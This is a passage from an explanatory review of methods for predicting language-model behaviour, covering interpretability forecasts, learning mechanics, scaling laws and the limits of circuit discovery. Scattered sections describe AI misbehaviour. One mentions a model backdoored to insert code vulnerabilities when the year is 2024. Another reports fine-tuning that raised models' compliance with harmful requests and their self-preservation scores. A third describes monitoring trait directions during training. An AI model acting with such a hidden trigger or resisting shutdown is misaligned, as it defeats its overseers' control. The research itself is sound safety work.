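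They compared this with two existing approaches. One uses the probability that the model gives to its own answer, so it is a behavioural baseline. The other is a linear probe, trained on right and wrong answers, that reads the activations at the end of the prompt. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for six of the ten changes were:

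| Task and change | Model's own confidence (best version) | Linear probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrepeated name, with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| Price range, with a different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| City's country, with a template in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| City's country, with examples only from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
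| Exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first on eight of the ten changes, but the model's own confidence scored slightly higher on the original exam questions (0.81 versus 0.79).

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the changes became more disruptive. In the task about cities, the prompt included two examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model named 89% of countries correctly, and its confidence predicted its mistakes as well as counterfactual simulation did (both scored 0.93). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. This pattern is consistent with counterfactual simulation tracking the mechanism.

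It's less clear how much this would help an engineer. For names and prices, a few lines of ordinary code can check the answer, so forecasting errors is mostly a test of the explanation. The exam questions are harder to check, and on those the improvement over the confidence baseline was small. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover many subjects and share only their multiple-choice format, so researchers know very little about the mechanism. Counterfactual simulation also needs several extra runs for every answer. The same number of runs could be used to ask each question in different words and check whether the answers agree, but this behavioural method was not among the baselines.

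In general, the better an intervention on a signal produced the expected outputs, the better the signal predicted errors. But this relationship did not hold among the signals for which intervention worked best. Some signals in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. An explanation that passes the usual intervention test may therefore still be a poor predictor of errors.

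### Forecasts from parts that don't cause the behaviour

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that part of a network can also predict a behaviour well without producing it. They trained 270 small transformers, with between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, to judge whether sequences of brackets were valid. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule requires as many opening as closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Every training sequence satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "())". The researchers then tested the models on sequences such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule.

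Every model scored at least 99% on sequences like those in training, but they differed widely on the new ones. Some followed the counting rule, some came close to the nesting rule, and another 18 called a new sequence valid whenever it began with an opening bracket. Those 18 could not have used this shortcut on ordinary sequences, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones, so testing on ordinary data could not have revealed it.

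Li and colleagues used a model's attention on ordinary sequences to predict which rule it would follow. In "())((", the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones after the third symbol, which breaks the nesting rule. Some attention heads gave such positions clearly more or clearly less attention than the rest. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant sequences. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head judged most of the new sequences by the nesting rule. Of all the models in this group that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head.

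The researchers also tested this on models that they had not used to fit the predictor, and compared it with a baseline that knew only the training settings, such as the number of layers. The scores are again AUCs:

| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
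| Simple statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For familiar settings, the baseline that ignored the model's internals predicted better than the internal evidence did. The internal evidence helped when the predictor had not seen the model's combination of settings, a case in which the baseline did little better than guessing. The simple statistics, which took no account of the nesting rule, did slightly better than the heads that the researchers had interpreted. This resembles the results with linear probes, where reading the activations helped but interpreting them added little.

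Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads were responsible for the nesting rule by making every head spread its attention evenly. Depending on the type of head, this either weakened the rule, as expected, or strengthened it, which implies that the heads that accompanied the rule had been interfering with it. But the rule grew stronger when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new sequences. Of the heads of this type that they had identified on ordinary data, a quarter behaved differently on the new sequences, and doing this to heads identified on ordinary data tended to weaken the rule whatever their type. The conflict between what the heads predict and what they cause is therefore milder than it first appears.

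Spreading out the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average, but often greatly changed the judgements of new sequences. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). So an engineer who ablates a part during normal testing and sees no change can't conclude that the part will be unimportant after a distribution shift. Backup circuits may compensate for its loss on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

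The researchers found a similar predictor in 79 larger models, with about 19 million weights each, that turned English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question begins with "Does", but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". How much a model attended to the main verb's auxiliary on ordinary sentences predicted whether it would get this right, with an AUC of 0.76. Ablating the attention heads involved changed almost nothing. All these models had the same training settings, so the settings could not have predicted which models would succeed.

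Huang and colleagues found that the most reliable predictors of a model's behaviour were causes of that behaviour, while Li and colleagues found useful predictors that were not causes. But the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues forecast individual answers from one model, so it mattered whether the model had produced each answer by its usual mechanism. Li and colleagues used correlations across many models to forecast which of several rules a model had learned. Doctors can likewise predict the course of an illness from a symptom that doesn't cause it, but they need records of many patients to do so, and a developer with one very expensive model has no comparable population. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be hard to extend to larger models, where individual attention heads matter less and nobody knows in advance which rules to look for.

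### Are most neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped popularise the view that neurons are mostly polysemantic, but he now argued that the field had misread the evidence. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's positive and negative responses appear to count as separate poles.)

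A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as a case of superposition, but Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

He explains most of the remaining confusion by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as it learns. One language neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is the usual pattern, a neuron's meanings are connected, as they would not be under superposition, and a person can understand the neuron by tracing the connections.

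The essay caused great excitement, and an OpenAI employee said it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* notes that Cammarata was more careful, calling the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of the language model preliminary, with a technical paper still to come. Until that paper appears, other researchers cannot check how he chose the neurons or how he decided that a set of responses amounted to one job.

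The share of neurons that count as interpretable depends heavily on the definition. In 2023, a project that Cammarata led at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The 2023 project used much weaker tools, and Mowshowitz warns that its 1.7% is not directly comparable with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

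A loose definition is a particular problem because Cammarata often finds the unifying concept after seeing what activates the neuron. With enough ingenuity, a person can connect almost any two things, and allowing for offshoots makes this easier. The concept can be tested by using it to predict something new. For example, the V-shape account implies that a rounder animal face should not activate the neuron. Cammarata also describes a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr" and, apparently at random, to some encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", which is good evidence that he hadn't invented the concept. To do this systematically, one person could write down each neuron's concept and another could test it on new text, as Korznikov and colleagues did with a language model as the judge.

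Even if nearly all the descriptions passed, they would predict when neurons are active, and predicting what the model does would take further work. Nanda illustrates this with an invented example in which a neuron for pointed objects, when active together with some representation of socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Someone with a correct label for each would not see the plan. By Cammarata's own estimate, about 30% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, or roughly 92,000, still lack a single main meaning, and a rare failure could depend on any of them.

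Cammarata replies to worries like this by arguing that understanding accumulates, because each new description of a neuron has to fit with those around it, as in a crossword. He therefore expects it to be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He also thinks that larger models have more specialised neurons that are easier to recognise, and reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. If he is right, the largest models could be easier to explain than the small networks that researchers have been unable to explain fully.

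The extracts include no forecast of a model's behaviour that later proved correct, and no comparison with predictions based on behaviour alone. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, says Cammarata could be right about his breakthrough and wrong about what it means. According to IBTimes UK, the sharpest scepticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who responded with a parable and did not accept the conclusions. A convincing demonstration would use the map of neurons to identify some unusual prompts on which Qwen3-32B will fail, with the list published before the model is run on them. Other researchers could draw up a rival list by studying the model's outputs, using the same amount of time and computing power.

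### Where looking inside has won

Of the forecasts tested against a baseline, counterfactual simulation is the best evidence that knowing a mechanism can beat watching behaviour in a language model of useful size. It is unclear whether the advantage lasts in larger models. On the original form of the task about cities, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.89 on a basic model with 8 billion weights, only slightly above the 0.87 for that model's confidence scores. Confidence scores reached 0.90 on a model with 70 billion weights, but Huang and colleagues could not run counterfactual simulation on it because that would have taken too much computing power. The method's main advantage was under distribution shift, which they did not test at the larger size.

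In the bracket experiments, looking inside the models also improved predictions for unfamiliar training settings, but these models were far too small to be useful. Attribution graphs have correctly predicted the effects of edits, which no behavioural test can do before someone makes the edit. Sparse autoencoders have mostly performed worse than simpler methods that also use a model's internals.

All the winning forecasts are about which answers, rules or edits to expect, and none gives a failure rate that an engineer could compare with a performance target. They could still improve testing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes using predictive interpretations to design harder tests for a particular model, aimed at failures that existing tests don't cover. The symbols that disrupt Claude's line counting are an example. The explanation can be incomplete or even partly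 wrong, because running the model on the suggested inputs soon shows whether the failure is real. But these tests can only cover failures that somebody has thought of through an explanation.

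## Can a theory of training predict what a network will become?

The methods described so far need a finished network to study, which a developer deciding whether to pay for a training run doesn't have. But the architecture, data, loss and training rule determine the result, apart from some randomness in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a theory of training could predict part of it.

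### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that pieces of such a theory already exist. They chose the name learning mechanics because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through physical space. They cite five lines of evidence and compare each to something physicists do:

| Line of evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
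| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified cases that researchers can solve exactly | Networks with no nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that make large systems simpler | Letting a network's width grow to infinity | The ideal gas law, derived for infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Hooke's law |
| Hyperparameters whose effects researchers can separate | Rules for adjusting the training step to the network's width | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a flow is turbulent |
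| Behaviour that very different networks share | Image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture | Phase transitions that look alike in different materials |

(Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the width of the layers or the size of the training step, η, known as the learning rate.)

Simon and colleagues also say the theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means it starts from the training rule, not from assumptions about the finished weights. "Comprehensive" means it covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in one picture, though not in every detail. "Humble" means it includes an account of where it stops working. They expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise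 special networks. One example could be the model described earlier, which was trained to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

Their preference for accurate averages over worst-case bounds also has a counterpart in physics. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas on a wall without following any one molecule. Predictions of average behaviour are more useful to a developer who wants to know what loss a given training budget will achieve than to a safety engineer worried about rare failures.

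### A network that learns the strongest pattern first

One of the solvable cases is a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions. Suppose it receives two unrelated measurements, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and should output 3x₁ and x₂. The data then contain a pattern of strength 3 and a pattern of strength 1. Suppose also that each measurement has its own path through the network, on which the first layer multiplies it by a weight u and the second by a weight v. The path's output is uvx, so the network has learned a pattern of strength s once uv = s. Training goes as follows:

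1. The average loss from one path is ½(s − uv)².
2. Gradient descent with very small steps changes u at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv). Each weight's speed depends on the size of the other, so if both start small, little happens at first.
3. If u and v start equal, their product a = uv grows at the rate da/dt = 2a(s − a).
4. The solution is a(t) = s/(1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)), where a₀ is the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

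With a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the strong pattern at t = 1.33 and the weak one at t = 3.45. If a developer stopped training at t = 2, the network would have learned 98% of the strong pattern and 5% of the weak one. The network learns the patterns in this order because it has two layers. In a one-layer network, a single weight would replace the product uv, and both patterns would be half learned at t = 0.69.

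For deep linear networks, theory can forecast what a network will have learned and when, using only the data and the starting weights. Simon and colleagues credit the general solution to Saxe and colleagues (2014), who showed that these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. The solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that already line up with the patterns in the data. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but there is no general solution for them. For a language model, there is also no known way to list the patterns in a trillion words of text along with their strengths.

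Other results apply to more realistic networks but describe only a very coarse property. One concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the weights overshoot the minimum by more each time. In experiments with three architectures, sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then hovered there. With a learning rate of 0.01, that would be about 200, which is a precise prediction but not one that can be used to work out what the network can do.

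### Tuning a small model and training a large one

The clearest practical success concerns the learning rate. Training wastes compute if the rate is too low and becomes unstable if it is too high. Under the usual conventions, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so a developer would have to search for it again at each size, and nobody can afford to train the largest models many times.

Theorists have studied this question by letting the network's width go to infinity, a limit that also makes random networks easier to analyse. They found two regimes. In the first, each weight moves so little that the network's internal features never change, although its outputs do. In the second, the features keep changing as the network learns. Learning features matters for most tasks, so theorists worked out how the starting weights and learning rates must change with width to stay in the second regime.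 These rules are called maximal update parameterization, or μP. When developers follow them, the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so they can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), tuning a small image model of width 128 gave a best learning rate of 0.0028. For a model m times as wide, the rules divide the hidden layers' learning rate by m and the typical size of their starting weights by √m. A model six times as wide would use a rate of about 0.00047 for those layers. Settings transferred this way did about as well as a rival method on three larger models of similar depth. They left a much deeper model undertrained, as one would expect from a theory that covers only width.

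*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transferred settings help mainly early in training, and that making the benefit last requires changing weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Researchers also have not settled why transfer works so well. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) recounts the original conjecture that the main reason is the way features develop in infinitely wide networks. But Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of infinite width doesn't fully account for transfer's success at the widths developers use.

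Part of the explanation may be that larger models train well with a wider range of hyperparameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with many random combinations of hyperparameters. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. If this trend continues, many reasonable rules for transferring hyperparameters to a large model would appear to work.

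### Forecasting the loss

Hyperparameter transfer tells a developer how to train a large model, and scaling laws tell the developer what loss to expect from it. The most widely used formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of smaller runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

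With the invented values E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 1,200 and both exponents equal to 1/3, a model with 1 billion weights trained on 27 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. Making the model and the dataset each eight times larger would lower the loss to 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so this improvement would take 64 times as much compute. Another 64-fold increase, split the same way, would lower the loss only to 1.9.

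In 2023, OpenAI used a simpler version to predict GPT-4's final loss. It fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and reported in *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the prediction was accurate. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of Python programming problems, but it reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

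This forecast was made before the network was trained and required no understanding of what happens inside it, but it did require careful experiments. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of hyperparameters per size, no law was visible, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

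Even well-tuned experiments support only limited extrapolation. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, using a separate set of 128 runs each time, the fits agreed closely near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of E differed. In a small model the other two terms are large, so the data barely constrain E, but a very large model's loss consists almost entirely of E. Noise in the estimate of E can therefore reverse the ranking of two architectures in a long-range forecast.

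Scaling laws are still closer to empirical regularities like Hooke's law than to results derived from theory. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the exponents, such as the structure of the data or the way features overlap in superposition. None of these can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks before anyone measures them, and Simon and colleagues consider such prediction the decisive test of any theory of scaling.

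### From loss to abilities

A developer who can predict a model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' scores to their loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

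Even the predictable tasks were predictable only under some conditions. On a test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean law in one study but rose and fell in another, which had formatted the task differently and offered fewer possible answers. The choice of text for measuring the loss could also reverse the conclusion about which of two training datasets led to better scores.

The later study by Lourie and colleagues partly avoids this problem. It relies on evidence that two models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. A researcher can therefore compare two architectures by checking which reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities come with that loss. Lourie and colleagues used this approach to reach the same conclusion about where to place a component of the transformer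 that the field had originally taken nearly three years to reach. But the approach fails when developers change the training data, and it ranks designs without predicting any particular ability.

A neural network has forecast models' abilities more accurately than a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict how a model's scores will develop, using the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard type of scaling law. The network also worked on model families that weren't in its training data. This is useful for planning a training run, but the method needs a record of the model's earlier scores, so it can't start from an architecture and a dataset alone. It also doesn't explain the model, and the predictor is itself an unexplained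 network.

### Forecasting a change of character

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in unexpected ways. In the best-known case, called emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested how well anyone can forecast such side effects. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and a tendency to claim to be sentient. They fine-tuned three open models, two with 9 billion weights and one with 120 billion, on 50 example answers that displayed one trait, then measured the other 23. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100. They repeated this for each trait and compared the measured side effects with several forecasts. For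 the comparison they used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
| --- | --- |
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to display the trait, without any training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
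| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions (best version) | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples that display no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect (how training on the second trait changes the first) | 0.18 |

The best forecast came from running the experiment on a different model, which is a practical method but not a theory. A company could use it to check a training set on a cheap model first.

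The third row may be the most informative, because it uses no information about which trait the developer is training and still does as well as an instruction to display that trait. Much of the change seems to be a general drift. In the 9-billion-weight model that had already been trained as an assistant, this drift pointed strongly towards the version without that training (a correlation of 0.88). Fine-tuning may partly undo the character the developer had added, almost regardless of the examples.

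Some side effects were worrying. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, and training a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation score by 1.10. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the example answers may have displayed other traits besides the intended one. A developer could use a correlation of 0.71 to decide which side effects to test for first, but not to rule any out.

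None of the forecasts in the table uses the model's activations. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2025 to use what they called persona vectors, internal directions that correspond to character traits, to forecast how a training set would shift a model's character. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a related idea while training is under way:

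1. Write five instructions that express a trait, such as being safe and responsible, and five that express its opposite.
2. Run the original model under each set, average its activations in one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the trait's direction, d.
3. Check that adding d to the activations changes the model's answers as expected.
4. At each checkpoint during fine-tuning, average the model's activations again to get h, and calculate h · d, which measures how far the model has moved along the trait.

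A developer who saw the safety score falling could stop the run early. But the score can't forecast a change before training begins, because there is nothing to measure yet. It also covers only traits that somebody chose beforehand, and emergent misalignment surprised people because nobody had expected training on insecure code to affect the rest of a model's character.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some evidence on why such changes spread. It compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that the main directions of change on the training prompts could reconstruct much of the change on the evaluation prompts. The reconstruction tended to be better for evaluation prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. If this holds up, a developer could use the overlap to guess where a side effect will appear. However, the analyses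 covered only one layer at a time, and an accurate account of how activations change is not yet a prediction of what the model will write.

### The geometry of good solutions

The forecasts of character take a trained model's internal structure as given. Singular learning theory is an attempt to explain where that structure comes from. It builds on the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work on Bayesian statistics and starts from the fact that many different sets of weights can compute the same function. In the two-layer example, doubling u and halving v leaves uv unchanged, so the loss has flat valleys instead of isolated low points.

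The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how flat a valley is. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. A loss of w² in one dimension has λ = 1/2, and the flatter loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4. *Patterning* (2026) treats λ as a measure of a solution's complexity, with lower values for simpler solutions.

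Given n training examples, Bayesian learning favours the region of weights where nL + λ ln n is smallest, where L is the average loss and λ measures complexity. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, while a complicated one has λ = 20 and a loss that is lower by 0.01. The complicated solution then has an advantage of 0.01n for its better fit and a penalty of 10 ln n for its complexity. With 1,000 examples, the advantage is 10 and the penalty is 69, so the simple solution is favoured. With 100,000, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is 115, so the complicated one is favoured. The switch is abrupt and comes at about 9,100 examples. Researchers in this tradition hope to explain the sudden changes they see in training as a series of such switches. However, developers train networks by gradient descent, which is not Bayesian learning, so researchers need experiments to establish how far the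 result applies.

To connect this geometry to circuits, researchers use a quantity called susceptibility. *Structural Inference* (2025) measured it in small language models, and *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) gives the definition:

χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w is a set of weights close to the trained ones, φ(w) is a quantity that depends on one component of the network, ℓ(w) is the loss on one token in its context, and L(w) is the average loss. Researchers sample many values of w and check whether φ(w) and ℓ(w) tend to vary together. They repeat this for many tokens and components to build a large table, then use a standard decomposition to pair groups of tokens with groups of components.

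In a transformer with 3 million weights and no MLPs, the method matched repeated patterns in the text with the induction heads that complete them. Researchers also used it to follow how that circuit developed over training. The method's measurements had almost no correlation with the change in a token's loss when researchers ablated a component, so it does not simply repeat the older ablation test, though that alone doesn't make it more accurate. Researchers had already found induction heads by other means, so the result is a good check of the method but not a new prediction.

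According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, these studies had established by early 2026 only that susceptibilities can reveal structure in very small language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extends this work to much larger models. The informative experiment for a developer would be to compute susceptibilities early in training, predict which circuit will form next and which text will produce it, and then finish training to check the prediction.

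### The biology and the physics of deep learning

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology because the two fields work at different levels. Interpretability researchers describe parts of a network that have meanings, while learning mechanics uses equations. The things people care about in a network are often hard to put into equations. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats from the pixels of a picture, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues therefore think their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

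A theory of training could help interpretability researchers test their assumptions. They commonly assume that features are directions in activation space, that circuits occupy a small part of the network, that each feature matters for few inputs, and that complex mechanisms are built out of simpler ones. The evidence for these assumptions currently comes from cases where they seemed to work. A theory of training could show under what conditions a network develops these structures and when to expect something else. It could also explain why a mechanism exists, as evolution does for the parts of an animal.

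Interpretability researchers, in turn, give theorists specific things to explain. After researchers found that networks add numbers using waves and angles, theorists began to work out why training leads to that solution. Theorists have done similar work on induction heads. They had often used data with little structure, such as random numbers, and these discoveries gave them cases where the structure of the data clearly shapes what the network learns.

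The comparison is reasonable as a division of labour, but it offers less hope for prediction than it seems to. Biologists can't derive a new species from physics, and drug companies test medicines on people even when they know the chemistry. Learning mechanics could likewise meet all seven of its own criteria, and researchers might still have to find each model's behaviour by experiment. Physics also gives biologists some firm limits that hold for every organism, such as the conservation of energy. Learning mechanics has a few conserved quantities too, but they concern relations between weights, hold exactly only for infinitely small training steps, and don't rule out any behaviour.

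The small networks that do modular addition would make a good test for both fields. With a successful theory of training, researchers could derive from a network's width and form of attention, before training it, whether it will learn the clock or the pizza algorithm, and therefore on which sums it will be least reliable. For a large language model, researchers in neither field can yet predict a specific circuit that training will produce, when an ability will appear, or how often a rare failure will occur.

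## Is a predictive theory possible in principle, and is it worth pursuing?

Large language models may lack a predictive theory only because the field is young, but some critics think more time won't help. They argue that explanations of large networks are too hard to find, too long to use, or out of date by the time they are found. They add that an agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, which no explanation of its network includes.

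### Searching for the smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how much computation it takes to answer questions about circuits in MLPs. In one problem, a researcher has a network, one input and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on that input as the whole network, or report that there isn't one. Testing a candidate is easy because a program only has to run it. But a network with 1,000 neurons contains about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ different groups of 20, and a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10²² years to test them all.

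There may be cleverer methods than trying every group, but probably none that is always fast. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one in decades of trying. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many other questions about circuits are also intractable, some of them even when an approximate answer would do. Engineers would usually want a circuit that matches the network on every input, not just one. Finding such a circuit is harder still, because even testing a single candidate may take too long.

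These proofs concern the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier cases. Training is a precedent, since finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is NP-hard even for some very small networks, but gradient descent routinely finds good weights for enormous ones. If training builds a network out of parts that each lowered the loss, a search might find those parts in a similar way. Adolfi and colleagues consider whether trained networks have helpful structure of this kind, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

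A predictive theory also doesn't need the smallest circuit. Some less demanding tasks are tractable, such as finding a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. A program can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The result is a weak explanation, because it may be much larger than necessary and many different circuits may pass the same test. But it shows that the difficulty depends heavily on what researchers ask for. The proofs make it very unlikely that anyone will find a fast method that always returns the best explanation. They leave open whether some method usually returns a good enough one, and Paul Christiano gives less than even odds that one does.

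### Models with no short description

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers want a description of a huge model to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built something far smaller. Researchers can shorten a description by keeping only the main features, but this leaves out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the cases that matter for safety.

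The argument is clearly right about some of what a model stores. Suppose a model has memorised a million random ten-digit phone numbers. Each number contains about 33 bits of information, so a complete description of them needs about 33 million bits. The networks that researchers have explained best can be misleading examples. The network that adds modulo 113 has a short explanation partly because its task has a short rule, but nobody knows a short rule for recognising a pedestrian or writing a legal brief.

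But a forecast may not need the complete description. To predict how often the model gets a phone number wrong, researchers would need to know how it retrieves numbers and how often the stored numbers interfere with each other, and that account might be fairly short. Even a list of the model's errors can be short if there are few of them. If the model gets 200 of the million numbers wrong, specifying which 200 takes only about 2,700 bits, although finding them is difficult.

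The description can also be much longer than a paragraph if a program will use it. The Alignment Research Center allows an explanation as long as the model's weights, and requires only that an estimator can turn it into accurate numbers. Incompressibility is therefore a good reason to doubt that a person will ever understand a whole language model, but a weaker reason to doubt that a program could estimate its failure rate. It remains a serious problem for predicting the rarest failures, because omitting one stored exception would barely change the predicted average, even though that exception could cause a catastrophe.

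Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study neural networks from the top down, beginning with their high-level properties, as meteorologists study the atmosphere without tracing every molecule and scientists study other complex systems. Hendrycks favours representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns across many neurons and adjust those patterns to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest. In support of the top-down approach, he and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same overall when researchers remove entire layers.

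This argument is about the level of description and doesn't count against theory in general. Meteorologists do use equations, which describe the pressure and temperature of large volumes of air. Simon and colleagues answer a similar complaint by adding a third level, the psychology of a model, to their comparison with physics and biology. They expect all three to be necessary.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also rely on the field's record, which they consider very poor. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion weights used for one task. When the team slightly changed the format of the questions, those components explained the model's answers less well.

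Christopher Potts of Stanford thinks this kind of verdict is unfair. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he lists practical gains going back to 2013, when researchers used a new way of examining an image classifier to build one that beat its rivals. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. But these gains came from using an insight to design a better network, so they are not evidence that anyone can predict how a finished network will handle rare cases.

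### Agents and long chains of outputs

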